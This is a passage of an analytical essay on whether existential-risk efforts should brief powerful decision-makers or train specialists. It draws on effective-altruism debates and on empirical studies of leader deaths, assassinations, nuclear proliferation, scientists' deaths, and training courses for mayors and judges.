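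Suppose a minister has a thousand times the resources of a specialist and devotes a thousandth of them to existential risk, while the specialist devotes everything. If both use what they devote equally well, they do the same amount of good, and raising the minister's share to two thousandths achieves as much as training a second specialist. The formula therefore gives no general reason to prefer committed people, because it multiplies resources by the share devoted, and very large resources can make up for a very small share.

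The third factor, realisation, causes more trouble because it can be zero or negative. The Centre for Effective Altruism notes that this is a particular risk in poorly explored areas such as the long-term future, and gives sensationalist warnings about AI as a likely example. If the minister misunderstands the problem and her realisation is minus one, doubling her dedication doubles the damage, and her thousandfold resources make it a thousand times worse than the same mistake by an equally dedicated specialist. Someone who has thought about a subject for two hours is more likely to make such a mistake than someone who has worked on it for ten years. That is a reason to improve a powerful person's understanding before trying to increase her dedication.

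The model fits decisive roles badly in other ways. For people whose contribution is their work, the centre defines dedication as roughly the probability that they choose careers mainly for impact. A minister who would never consider changing career scores close to zero, which brings the product close to zero, even if her refusal of one permit would prevent a pandemic. Her yearly average also hides the possibility that she ignores the problem for eleven months and then gives it her full authority for one afternoon. And the centre had no measure of influence, not even a guess, so it could not say how large a minister's first factor is.

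The centre thought that each factor varies at least tenfold within the movement, and that their product therefore varies at least a thousandfold. Improving one factor is also worth more when the others are high. For both reasons, the centre decided to put more effort into helping the movement's most promising members. But such people are also harder to improve, so the centre left open how much to focus on them.

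### One decision or a general outlook

Outreach to powerful people can either ask them for something specific or try to change how they think. Thomas Larsen, who, with two colleagues, had argued that more people should try to buy time before advanced AI arrives, debated this choice with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth compared outreach to selling hospital software. A sensible start-up finds out who decides on purchases at each hospital and speaks to that person, rather than advertising in medical magazines. He thought campaigners should likewise find out who at an AI company decides, for instance, whether to publish an advance, and explain enough of the reasoning for that person to see why the proposed choice is right. Vague agreement that AI might be catastrophic was not enough, in his view. He said persuading ordinary employees might do some good, but not much for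 each hour spent.

Larsen agreed that reaching the decision-maker directly was better. He still valued the indirect route because good decisions were so important and because he had the impression that OpenAI then had only about a hundred employees, few of them far from the leadership. Wentworth granted that with a hundred people, one might as well talk to them all. OpenAI has since grown far beyond that size, so this part of Larsen's argument no longer applies.

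Their deeper disagreement was about whether campaigners need to know in advance which decisions they hope to influence. Larsen could not list them, since the critical ones would probably arise inside a company, in circumstances no outsider had imagined. He wanted staff at every level to be ready to think well about them. Asked for an example, he described a low-level employee who runs tests while a system is in training and notices its abilities rising far beyond human level. She stops the run and shows the graph to the leadership, who warn a rival company, and both companies stop. Wentworth replied that campaigners who cannot name a decision may not know what they are doing, and may recruit others who don't know either. He also doubted that anyone could make an organisation of more than about a hundred people behave sensibly as a whole. If promotions depend on a product passing safety tests,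 employees will learn to build products that pass, even if each of them is vaguely worried about catastrophe.

Larsen's story supports broad outreach because it shows that someone outside the boardroom, whom a list of chief executives would miss, could briefly hold a decisive role. But it also counts against light nudging. She succeeds because she understands what the graph means and has the nerve to halt an expensive project, and few people would get either that understanding or that nerve from one conversation.

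Wentworth thought a poorly understood warning could be worse than none. By his account, Elon Musk was among the first prominent people to take the danger seriously, but promptly decided that the problem was too little access to advanced AI, and so helped found OpenAI. Whether this did harm overall is disputed, and Wentworth said only that it was not uncommon to think it did. Larsen accepted that alarm could do harm as well as good, and gave this as a reason to concentrate on companies that were already racing.

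A comment on the exchange placed more weight on deep understanding than either side had. The commenter would rather have one project manager who truly grasped how hard it is to make AI safe than five who each agreed to a particular delay in publishing. The commenter saw the problem as a person's "deep orientation", since someone who aims to invent human-level AI will keep finding ways to do it, whatever single steps she agrees to postpone. The comment added that decision-makers are hard to reach and wary of manipulation, and that the people who gradually shape the outlook of future leaders are often not those who hold power now.

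The exchange rate of five to one is an intuition, but the earlier example allows a rough check. In that example, 20 hours with a person shifted one choice by 2 percentage points, and 2,000 hours shifted it by 30. Suppose the short effort affects only the choice discussed, while the long one changes her outlook and so shifts every important choice she makes. The long effort then does more per hour only if she faces at least seven decisions of similar importance. A minister who will rule on one laboratory permit faces far fewer, but the head of a leading AI company, who settles questions of staffing, security and computing power every month, could face more than seven within a year.

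### How much of the reasoning people need

Decision-makers can change their outlook on existential risk without changing their philosophy. Many people in the field came to it through effective altruism and then through longtermist concern for the far future. Claire Zabel, who led the funder Open Philanthropy's grantmaking to grow the longtermist community, argued in a 2022 memo that recruiters should start with these ideas less often and with the danger itself more often. If a catastrophe may come soon, people have ordinary reasons to prevent it, because they and their families might die. She asked colleagues to imagine waking without their memories and learning about the risks for the first time. They would be unlikely to decide that moral philosophy about distant generations was the best way to start recruiting help.

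Zabel was writing about people who would do substantial work on the problem, so her argument does not show that a nudge is enough. It does suggest that a nudge has less to convey. An official can understand why she should refuse a dangerous experiment without learning the philosophy, and less of a shorter message is lost as it is passed on. Zabel herself acknowledged the best evidence against her argument, that she knew relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risks who had been drawn in by the danger alone, though this was less true by 2023, when she published the memo. The survey data on how specialists came to the field, discussed later, are also relevant here.

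One reader replied that conclusions go out of date. If the movement had stopped explaining its principles in the early 2010s and promoted only its favourite causes, it might have taken much longer to notice the risks from new technology. An official who has learned a conclusion without the reasons has the same problem. If she knows that one family of viruses is dangerous but not why, she may approve work on a more dangerous one. This matters much more for a decision due in twenty years than for one due next year.

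Kaj Sotala, by contrast, wanted to spread the reasoning and let people choose their own goals. He imagined a thinker in a theocratic society that had no interest in science. The thinker could either found a small academy of exceptional researchers or spread attitudes that would bring about a scientific culture roughly a hundred years sooner. Sotala preferred the second option, because a society that values science will found many academies, while an indifferent one may forget whatever its only academy discovers. He concluded that effective altruists should help people do better within causes they already care about. For example, a charity that trains guide dogs could test which training methods work best, even if guide dogs are not the best use of money.

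Sotala's comparison assumes that both efforts succeed, but changing a civilisation's attitudes is surely less likely to succeed than founding an academy. Changing attitudes is also slow. If the dangerous decisions fall within ten years, the people who make them have already formed most of their habits of thought. One reader replied to Sotala by pointing to the Royal Society, an elite group whose members seem to have helped build Britain's scientific culture mainly by doing good science together. The reader also thought Sotala's plan would leave out the most valuable part of effective altruism, which is choosing between causes. Sotala answered that excellent work does not spread a mindset unless people notice it, and that most people have never heard of Norman Borlaug, the crop scientist whose work some credit with an enormous benefit to humanity. His plan would help most against risks decades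 away, where a civil service that routinely asks about small chances of disaster might catch a hazard that no specialist has yet described.

### When each effort needs the other

Informed leaders and specialists need each other, though much of this dispute treats them as alternatives. A minister who accepts that engineered viruses could kill millions still needs a specialist to work out what to do and draft the rule, and the specialist needs someone with the authority to sign it. Working together also eases the problem of fidelity, because the minister doesn't have to remember an argument if she can recognise the kind of decision that requires help and knows whom to ask.

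A simple formula shows what this implies for a budget. It is an illustration, and nobody has estimated its terms. Let N now stand for the money spent on reaching decision-makers and S for the money spent on specialists, with N + S equal to a fixed budget B. Let the value of the whole effort be

value = N × S^a

The positive exponent a measures how strongly the value of reaching each decision-maker depends on the number of specialists. If a is 0.5, four times as many specialists make each contact twice as valuable. Because the terms multiply, spending nothing on either group produces no value.

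To find the best split, replace N with B − S, so that the value becomes (B − S) × S^a. Its rate of change as S grows is

S^(a−1) × [aB − (1 + a)S]

This is positive when S is small and negative when S is large, so the value peaks where the bracket equals zero. At that point, S = B × a/(1 + a), which leaves N = B × 1/(1 + a) for outreach. With a at 0.5, outreach gets two thirds of the budget and specialists get one third. With a at 1, each gets half. Modest errors in the split reduce the value only slightly. At a = 0.5, an even split achieves 92 per cent of the maximum, but spending a tenth on outreach and the rest on specialists achieves only about a quarter.

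The formula leaves out the diminishing returns to outreach described earlier. If N also has an exponent of 0.5, the best share for outreach at a = 0.5 falls from two thirds to one half.

At the best split, the ratio of specialist spending to outreach spending is a. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, made a similar argument without algebra. He wrote that a crew of a thousand builders should employ a surveyor, but if only two people are building the houses, neither should spend the year surveying. He wanted advocates to outnumber researchers, which in the formula means that a is below 1. But he counted 3.6 researchers per advocate, the ratio mentioned earlier. If advocates stand for outreach, researchers stand for specialists, and a is 0.5, that mix achieves about half as much as the best one. All new money should then go to outreach until there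 are two advocates per researcher, rather than being split two thirds to outreach and one third to specialists. The existing mix would be right only if a were 3.6, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers made each advocate's work about twelve times as valuable.

That seems implausibly high, but the count does not measure the quality of the research, and Green-Lowe's own organisation was short of money when he made the case. He conceded in *An Activist View of AI Governance* that a new field needs some abstract research, but thought that AI governance had largely done it. The CeSIA essay supports him with an example from biology. The American government's AI Action Plan mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, which specialists have long recommended, but screening is still not mandatory. However, the essay also says that nobody knows how to reliably align a superintelligence,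 which means making an AI far more capable than people act as they intend. Having more advocates would not give a leader an answer to that problem.

Influencing decision-makers and training specialists become substitutes when either can reduce the risk without the other. A minister who only has to refuse a permit needs little help from specialists. If specialists invent a safety technique that also makes AI systems work better, companies will adopt it for profit, with little need for a minister to act. If all useful work were like this, the total value would be the sum of the two efforts' values rather than their product, and with constant returns the whole budget should go to whichever effort achieved more per dollar.

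Real problems probably contain some of each. Suppose a is 0.5, but specialists also achieve something without any leader's help, and spending the entire budget on them would produce 30 per cent more than the best mix did under the original formula. The best split is then roughly 41 per cent for outreach and 59 per cent for specialists. The best split gives outreach nothing only if specialists working alone could achieve about 2.6 times as much as that original mix.

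## Evidence from changes of leader and deaths of leading scientists

Every calculation so far assumes that the person in a decisive role can change what happens. Comparing a country before and after a change of leader can't reliably test this, because leaders usually leave office for reasons connected with conditions there. American presidents tend to win re-election in booms and lose it in recessions, and coups are rarer when the economy is growing. If growth picks up after a president loses an election, her successor may have had nothing to do with it, because the slump in which voters removed her may have been about to end anyway.

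An unexpected death avoids this problem. When a leader dies of a heart attack or in a plane crash, the timing doesn't depend on the state of the economy, so researchers can treat the change of leader as a natural experiment. If growth then shifts by more than it normally does from one period to the next, the change of leader is the likely cause.

### Leaders who died in office

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) assembled a record of 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, because unrest may prompt a killing. Of the 77 deaths from illness or accident, 57 had usable growth figures from before and after the death. For each of these, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with average growth in the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death.

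They measured the size of the changes in growth, whether up or down, because a good leader may follow a bad one or the reverse, and the average change across the 57 deaths was almost exactly zero. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. If growth varied only by chance, the difference between two five-year averages would have a variance of about 2 × 6²/5, or 14.4. The actual variance around the deaths was 31 per cent higher, an excess of about 4.5. If a leader's quality is unrelated to her predecessor's, this excess is twice the variance of leader quality, which gives a standard deviation of √(4.5/2), or 1.5 points. A leader one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which after ten years makes the economy about 16 per cent larger than it would otherwise be.

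The result passed several checks. When Jones and Olken pretended that each leader had died five years earlier, the unusual swings disappeared. Growth in the previous year did not predict deaths, and the leaders who died resembled other leaders except that they were about eight years older. The evidence is good but not overwhelming, because chance alone would produce a result this strong about 6 times in 100 on one of their two main tests and about 2 times in 100 on the other.

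In some cases, growth changed sharply after a leader died. Under Samora Machel, who set up a one-party state in Mozambique and nationalised private land, income per person shrank by 7.7 per cent a year. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, his successor moved towards free markets and peace with the country's insurgents, and income per person grew by 2.4 per cent a year. But in many of the 57 cases, growth hardly changed.

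The effect on growth came from autocracies. Among 29 autocrats, a standard deviation of leader quality corresponded to 2.1 percentage points of annual growth, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. The effect was strongest in autocracies without political parties, though only nine deaths fell in that group. This fits the idea that institutions limit what one person can do. Jones and Olken also found that inflation changed after autocrats died. They found no unusual change in armed conflict, which is closer to existential risk than inflation, but they warned that wars may be too rare for 57 deaths to reveal an effect.

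### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

To study effects on institutions and war, the same economists used the assassinations they had previously excluded. Assassination attempts are more common in times of crisis, so comparing years with and without an attempt would be misleading. But once someone has fired a gun or set off a bomb, luck largely determines whether the leader dies. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall shortly before a bomb exploded, because bad weather had stopped him from flying back to Berlin and he had a train to catch. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, Uganda's dictator, and killed bystanders.

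Jones and Olken collected 298 assassination attempts on national leaders since 1875 for *Hit or Miss?* (2007 draft, published in a journal in 2009). Assassins used their weapons in 251 of the attempts and killed the leader in 59. Autocracies were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy within about a year if the leader was killed than if he survived. The gap remained after ten years but had mostly faded after twenty. Killing a democratic leader did not change the country's institutions.

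The results on war are weaker. In conflicts that had killed fewer than 1,000 people in a year, a leader's death made intensification about 33 percentage points more likely. In larger wars, a leader's death seemed to end the war sooner. Neither finding was significant on both of Jones and Olken's tests. A leader's death made no difference to whether a new war began, which is probably the most important of the three results for existential risk.

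These figures overstate the effect of an ordinary change of leader. Part of the gap between successful and failed assassination attempts may come from the failures, since an autocrat who survives may crack down on his opponents. Jones and Olken thought that the deaths explained most of the gap, but considered this analysis more speculative than the rest. They also found that when autocrats died naturally or by accident, institutions changed much less, and only under the most extreme autocrats. Much of the movement towards democracy may therefore be due to the killing and the disorder after it, rather than to differences between the leader and his successor.

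### How much of a leader's record is luck

A study of 57 deaths leaves out nearly all national leaders. Studying every leader gives far more data but makes it much easier to mistake luck for leadership. A leader who governs for eight good years will appear to have caused them, even if the economy would have boomed under anyone else.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, measured how much of the apparent effect comes from such coincidences. They first calculated how much of the variation in an outcome they could explain by who was in office. They then shuffled the order of the leaders within each country, keeping the length of each leader's time in office, and repeated the calculation. A shuffled list assigns most leaders to years in which they did not govern, so any variation it explains is mostly coincidence. They shuffled the leaders many times and checked how often a shuffled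 list explained as much variation as the real one.

American mayors show why this check is needed. The mayor's identity seemed to explain 61 per cent of the variation in changes in employment, but the shuffled lists explained just as much. The table shows some of Berry and Fowler's results. Its last column gives the share of shuffled lists that explained more of the variation than the real list, so a low figure is evidence that leaders matter.

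| Leaders | Outcome | Explained by real list | Explained by shuffled lists | Shuffled lists that did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, all countries | Economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| Countries always autocratic | Economic growth | 17.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% |
| Countries that changed system | Economic growth | 27.8% | 24.0% | 0.6% |
| Countries always democratic | Economic growth | 38.9% | 39.1% | 50.6% |
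| US state governors | Property crime | 18.2% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| US mayors | Employment | 60.8% | 60.6% | 42.9% |
| Chief executives | Return on assets | 13.6% | 14.7% | 41.1% |

The gap of about three points for national leaders understates their influence, because a shuffled list still puts some leaders in some of the right years. Using simulations to correct for this, Berry and Fowler estimated that leaders account for about 24 per cent of the variation in growth within countries. On that estimate, a standard deviation of leader quality corresponds to about 1.5 points of growth a year, which is nearly the same as the result from the study of deaths. This agreement also answers the concern that a sudden death may disrupt a government whoever takes over, because the shuffling test is much less sensitive to such disruption.

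Researchers still disagree about democracies. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated each leader's contribution separately and found that non-democratic leaders were no more likely than democratic ones to have a statistically significant effect. Few leaders of any kind had one, and average growth during a leader's tenure was almost uninformative about her contribution. Like Jones and Olken, Berry and Fowler found little sign of leader effects in stable democracies, but their result for countries that had changed system shows that the effects also occur outside permanent dictatorships.

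Smith and Gray (2021), in *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context*, adapted the shuffling test for pre-modern history. Miller, in *Swineherds and Hogs on Ice*, applied it to the chief judges of American state supreme courts and found no evidence that their personal qualities affected how often their colleagues agreed.

Berry and Fowler studied nearly 600 large American firms from 1970 onwards and found that chief executives had a significant effect on only one of nine outcomes, the amount of cash a firm held. None of the nine concerned safety, and the head of an AI company who can't raise profits may still be able to postpone a product. The firms were also mostly established companies whose boards had chosen the chief executive, whereas a founder doesn't get the job that way.

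### Why selection makes some leaders interchangeable

Berry and Fowler's test can only find differences among the people who reach an office. If a company hires only excellent chief executives, the test will show no difference between them, even though a random member of the public would do far worse. Gautam Mukunda, a political scientist, built a general theory on this point in his book *Indispensable* (2012).

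Mukunda describes the path to power as a filter. In a strict system, colleagues watch candidates for years and can stop their rise. Those who get through are much alike, so whoever wins will do roughly what the others would have done. When the filter is lax, or a candidate bypasses it through fame, family connections or a sudden crisis, unusual people can reach the top. Some do far better or far worse than an ordinary candidate would have. Mukunda doubts that anyone can easily predict which, because the same trait may lead to triumph or disaster.

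Mukunda tested the idea on American presidents by comparing how long each had spent in high political office with how historians ranked him. Presidents with little experience were more likely to be near the top or the bottom. The best-known example at the top is Abraham Lincoln, who had served a single term in Congress. Among British prime ministers, Mukunda contrasts Neville Chamberlain, a product of the normal system whose likely alternatives would also have tried to appease Hitler, with Winston Churchill, whose party had kept him out of government for most of the 1930s. The test covers only a few dozen presidents, and historians' rankings partly reflect which of them faced a great war. But the theory gives a reason why leader effects would be hard to see in stable democracies and large firms.

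The filtering of leaders also makes it hard to influence the right people in advance. Strict filters make future leaders easy to find, because candidates spend years in a few well-known posts, but it then matters little which candidate is chosen. The choice matters a great deal where filters are lax, but few people can predict it. A founder who runs her own AI company has passed no such filter, and before she succeeded she would have been one of thousands of people with similar ambitions.

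### Former rebels and nuclear weapons

Jones and Olken regarded economic growth as a demanding test of whether one person matters, because growth depends on millions of people. A decision to build nuclear weapons depends on far fewer people and is much more closely related to existential risk. In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) knew of no country that had made a sustained effort to build them without its leader's support. They argue that this is true even in democracies, because such programmes are secret and leave leaders unusually free to decide.

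Fuhrmann and Horowitz asked whether a leader's past predicts the decision to seek nuclear weapons. They expected former rebels to be especially likely to want them, because former rebels have seen how easily governments fall, and so value independence and distrust allies' promises of protection, and because they are more willing to take risks. Among 1,322 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000, 41 in 16 countries tried to obtain nuclear weapons. In the main statistical model, a former rebel had nearly a 25 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, against about 4 per cent for an otherwise similar leader who had never been a rebel. Both figures assume that the leader has not yet spent any time in office without a weapons programme, so they are higher than the chances in a typical year.

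A leader's rebel past isn't random in the way the timing of a heart attack is. A country that has just fought for its independence is likely to choose a former fighter as its leader, and also to fear invasion and want a powerful deterrent. The leader's past would then predict the weapons programme without causing it. This selection problem is the main weakness of the study, and Fuhrmann and Horowitz tried to address it in several ways. They adjusted for recent civil wars, the political system and whether the leader had seized power. They also compared rebels with non-rebels in similar countries, and leaders of the same country with one another. The link held each time, although the comparison within countries could use only 621 of the 6,949 yearly observations, because it excludes every country that never tried to build the bomb.

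Their list of 41 leaders gives another reason for caution, because nearly half of the 29 former rebels on it came from just two countries. France and Yugoslavia each supply seven leaders, all of them former rebels. The seven French leaders held office between 1954 and 1959, most of them for about a year or less, and the weapons programme continued under every one. That looks more like a continuing policy than seven personal decisions. But the link also held when Fuhrmann and Horowitz counted only the leaders who started programmes, so inherited programmes do not explain all of it. In a later summary for arms-control specialists, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2015) recommended treating a rebel past as one warning sign among several.

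Whether these leaders can be influenced depends largely on why the link exists. If fighting in a rebellion taught them to distrust allies, other experiences or evidence might change that belief. If they became rebels and later sought the bomb because they are bold, a briefing on the dangers of nuclear weapons will probably achieve little. Fuhrmann and Horowitz think both explanations are true but do not measure how much each contributes.

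### Scientists whose fields went on without them

Researchers have also used unexpected deaths to estimate what a specialist contributes. *Superstar Extinction* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, 2010) followed the collaborators of 112 leading academic life scientists who had died prematurely and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The decline depended more on how close a collaborator's subject was to the dead scientist's than on whether the two had worked in the same place, which suggests that it came mainly from the loss of the scientist's ideas.

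A fall of that size adds up because a leading scientist has many collaborators. If she has 40 (an invented number), the loss would equal the whole output of two or three of them, on top of what she would have published herself. On this evidence, counting only a specialist's own papers leaves out part of what she adds.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died during their careers. After a death, the star's collaborators published about a fifth less in her specialities, but people who had never worked with her published about 8 per cent more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star while she was alive, and some of them took the field in new directions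 after she died.

A specialist's counterfactual effect may be smaller than the loss her colleagues feel, because other people do some of the work she would have done. It is unclear how far this applies to existential risk. The life sciences have many well-trained researchers who can move into a promising area when it opens, whereas a small field such as the control of dangerous biological research may have nobody ready to take over. The first specialists in a small field are harder to replace, but they can also set its assumptions for years. A funder can partly guard against this by training ten people with different approaches instead of spending the same money on a single celebrated researcher.

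### From replacing a person to changing one belief

A leader's death changes every trait of the person in office at once, including intelligence, temper, friends and views on inflation. Nudging a leader therefore probably has a much smaller effect than the ones in these studies. As a rough calculation, suppose leaders differ in 25 independent traits that matter equally for growth. Variances of independent traits add up, so each trait accounts for 1/25 of the variance and hence 1/5 of the standard deviation. The effect of one trait is then a fifth of the 1.5 points of growth, or 0.3 points. If a briefing moves a single belief by a fifth of the usual difference between leaders, its effect is 0.06 points a year. No study of national growth could detect this, because chance alone makes five-year averages differ by several points.

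The study of nuclear weapons is a better guide to influence on a single decision. It found a difference of about 21 percentage points between former rebels and other leaders. If that whole difference were causal, and a campaign of briefings had a tenth of the influence of having fought in a rebellion, the campaign would shift the choice by about 2 points, as assumed in the example of 1,000 briefings. If it had a hundredth of the influence, the shift would be about 0.2 points, and on the earlier figures a specialist who removes 0.001 points of risk a year would be the better investment. Nobody has measured that fraction, but a hundredth seems at least as plausible as a tenth for a few meetings with a busy official.

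But as the example of the health minister showed, a nudge can do more than a change of leader when no plausible candidate knows the relevant fact. Replacement studies miss such shared mistakes because they detect only differences between leaders. The weak results for democracies therefore have two possible explanations. Democratic leaders may have little power over the outcome, in which case briefing them wastes money. Or they may have power but use it alike, because similar people with similar information keep reaching office, in which case telling them a fact that none of them knows could be very valuable. Berry and Fowler acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish these possibilities.

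This evidence applies more directly to training specialists than to influencing decision-makers, because training someone adds a whole working person to a field, just as a death removes one. But the scientists in these studies were among the best in the world, and a new graduate of a training programme will usually contribute far less.

None of the studies measured existential risk. A catastrophe may depend on a single choice made in an afternoon, unlike growth, which results from many choices over several years. Publications show that a field is active, but papers on laboratory safety prevent accidents only if laboratories change their practice. The findings are most useful for estimating c, the chance that a role-holder's view settles the matter. They support a higher c for autocrats, for people who reached power by an unusual route, and for secret programmes that few others can stop. They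 support a lower c for mayors and for any policy that, like the French bomb, has already survived several changes of leader.

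## Experiments in teaching and informing officials

Deaths of leaders help researchers estimate c, but researchers can learn almost nothing from them about d, the shift that a campaign produces in a role-holder's choice. To estimate d, researchers have to change what officials know while the same people stay in office, then observe their decisions. A few teams have done this with mayors, judges and new civil servants, in contacts lasting from a few minutes to several weeks, but none of the decisions they studied could have caused a catastrophe.

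### Forty-five minutes with a mayor

The experiment closest to a nudge took place in Brasília in late 2016, at a convention where Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities trains mayors about to start a term. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) took 1,818 of the mayors and invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to an optional session on raising local tax revenue.

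At the session, an instructor spent half an hour explaining that towns can collect more tax by sending reminder letters. She described several trials, including one in Peru where a simple letter raised payment by 10 per cent and a letter adding that most people pay on time raised it by 20 per cent. She then took questions for 15 minutes, and each mayor left with a printed summary. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Some of the others never saw the invitation because the confederation had out-of-date contact details.

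Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the town halls. In the uninvited group, 32 per cent of towns used some form of reminder. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3), so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 21 points. The estimate was the same when Hjort and colleagues counted only answers from tax officials, who had little reason to tell the researchers what they wanted to hear.

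Graduates and younger mayors were more likely to attend, so comparing attenders with everyone else would have been misleading. Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to account for invited mayors who did not attend. Reversing that scaling implies that an invitation alone raised adoption by about 4 points. A funder who counts the people who hear a briefing should therefore use 10 points, and one who counts invitations should use 4. The 10-point estimate applies only to the kind of mayor who accepts an invitation.

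Mayors who attended also passed the message on to their tax officials. On average, people in the uninvited towns guessed an effect about 7 percentage points away from the 12 per cent that the instructor had presented. A mayor's attendance reduced that error by about a fifth, among tax officials as well as mayors. This is better than a pessimist would expect from the fidelity model, but "letters raise tax payments by 12 per cent" is easy to repeat, and the mayors had it in print.

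The reason the session worked is less clear. Some mayors may have learned that reminder letters exist, or started to think more about unpaid taxes. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well. If so, a campaigner with half an hour of a minister's time could leave out the studies and spend the time on what to do.

Conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The reminder letters were cheap, simple and not politically sensitive. Nobody lobbies against such letters, and the mayors already wanted the revenue. Mayors in Brazil have a good deal of personal power over local policy, and these mayors heard the advice at an event run by an organisation they trusted. By contrast, a health minister who refuses the flu experiment gains no revenue and antagonises the laboratory.

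### How far one study moves a belief

Hjort and colleagues ran a second experiment to see how officials change their minds. The participants were 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors. Each guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town, and could then buy the result of a real trial with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result then guessed again, privately, on a tablet.

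The new guess was roughly a weighted average of the official's first guess (two thirds) and the study's result (one third). If an official expected a gain of 0.2 standard deviations and the study had found 0.5, her new guess would typically be about 0.3.

Responses varied widely around the average. About 28 per cent of people did not change their guess, 43 per cent moved it part of the way towards the study's result, 13 per cent moved it past that result, and 15 per cent moved it in the opposite direction. Some of this variation is an artefact of the tablet, which accepted guesses only in steps of 0.1. But if even part of it is real, a campaign that reaches a thousand officials will leave several hundred with the same beliefs as before.

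Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but the difference was much smaller than statistics would justify. The Colombian trial had about 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one. If officials had followed the rules of probability and trusted each study only in proportion to its size, the weight they gave the study relative to their own first guess would have been about 11 times as high for Colombia as for Jamaica, but it was 1.8 times as high.

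Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville had found similar habits when they asked participants at a World Bank workshop to react to a hypothetical study. According to Hjort and colleagues, the median participant put half the weight on the study, a substantial share did not change their views, and people paid too little attention to how uncertain the result was. Vivalt and Coville also found that participants responded more strongly to good news about a policy than to bad news, which would leave them too optimistic on average. Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias in Brazil and did not find it, although their estimate for the larger studies was imprecise.

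Both habits would matter for existential risk. If Vivalt and Coville are right, an official who has been promoting a technology will discount a warning about it more than equally well-founded good news about it. The evidence about extinction consists mostly of wide ranges, and an official who ignores their width may treat a guess that the risk is between 0.1 and 10 per cent as a measurement, or dismiss it as just another number.

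### Two weeks of economics for judges

Between 1976 and 1998, the Economics Institute for Federal Judges taught sitting American judges basic economics and how it applies to law, which is close to what advocates of nudging propose. The legal scholar Henry Manne founded the programme, and corporations and conservative foundations paid for much of it. Judges stayed at a beachside hotel with their families, free of charge, and heard lectures from economists including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended.

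The course was light influence in that the judges returned to the same lifetime jobs, but it was much longer than a briefing. It lasted at least two weeks, and a reporter who visited an early three-week version described classes six days a week, from nine in the morning until sometimes after ten at night. That suggests each judge spent a hundred hours or more on the course. The organisers also sent judges material afterwards and invited them to further events.

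Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, used the timing of attendance to estimate the course's effect, because judges were not assigned to it at random. The institute admitted judges in the order they applied, and for about a decade it had more applicants than places, so the year a judge attended was partly accidental. The study compared the change in each judge's decisions after the course with the change among colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. Most federal courts assign cases more or less at random, so trained and untrained judges faced similar cases.

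After the course, appeal judges were about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against the government's labour and environmental agencies, whose regulations many of the movement's scholars thought too costly. Lower-court judges became 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. Both comparisons covered roughly the first five or six years after attendance. Ash and colleagues could not estimate later effects with much confidence because the judges they used for comparison soon took the course themselves.

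These estimates are weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. In several versions of the analysis, judges were already moving against the agencies in the three years before they attended, so some may have signed up because their views were changing. The effect on agency cases also disappears when the analysis gives equal weight to each case instead of each judge's year of work. Ash and colleagues reported in a 2022 abstract that trained judges also favoured laxer enforcement of competition law and issued more conservative decisions in economic cases generally, but their 2026 abstract mentions neither finding. The short-run analysis of competition law used only about 100 cases.

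To compare the course with other attempts at persuasion, Ash and colleagues calculated a persuasion rate, the share of people who would otherwise have chosen differently and whom the message moved:

persuasion rate = rise in the share choosing an option ÷ share who would not have chosen it anyway

They used their most cautious estimate for economic cases, a 5-point rise in conservative votes that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Before the course, 46 per cent of the judges' votes in these cases were conservative, so 54 per cent could change. The persuasion rate is 5/54, or about 9 per cent. For the Brazilian mayors, the same formula gives 10.3/68.3, or about 15 per cent.

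The formula also shows why d depends on what officials would do without the campaign. A briefing with a persuasion rate of 10 per cent raises the chance that a minister refuses the flu experiment by only 1 percentage point if nine ministers in ten would refuse anyway, but by 9 points if only one in ten would.

On the same cautious estimate, Ash and colleagues calculated that the whole programme may account for a tenth of the rise in the share of conservative votes between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. That share rose by about 20 percentage points, and a shift of 5 points among 40 per cent of judges accounts for 2 of them. That would be a large effect for a training course, though the programme took more than twenty years and reached close to half of the country's federal judges. A campaign on existential risk would rarely reach such a large share of decision-makers.

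The prison sentences suggest that teaching officials a general outlook can change their decisions in unintended ways. Criminal law was not a focus of the curriculum, and economic theory does not clearly favour prison, which deters crime but costs taxpayers money and takes people out of work. Judges nevertheless became harsher, by about 8 points for crimes other than drug offences and by less, possibly zero, for drug offences. The smaller increase for drug offences fits Friedman's use of his lectures to argue for legalising drugs. One former director, Henry Butler, used to tell judges at the end of the course that it should not change many of their results.

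The evidence from the judges supports Larsen's view that teaching can influence decisions nobody listed in advance. It also supports Wentworth's suspicion that teachers who cannot name the decisions may not know what they are teaching people to do. For example, teaching ministers to think more about extinction could turn out, ten years later, to have mainly affected defence budgets.

### New civil servants in Pakistan

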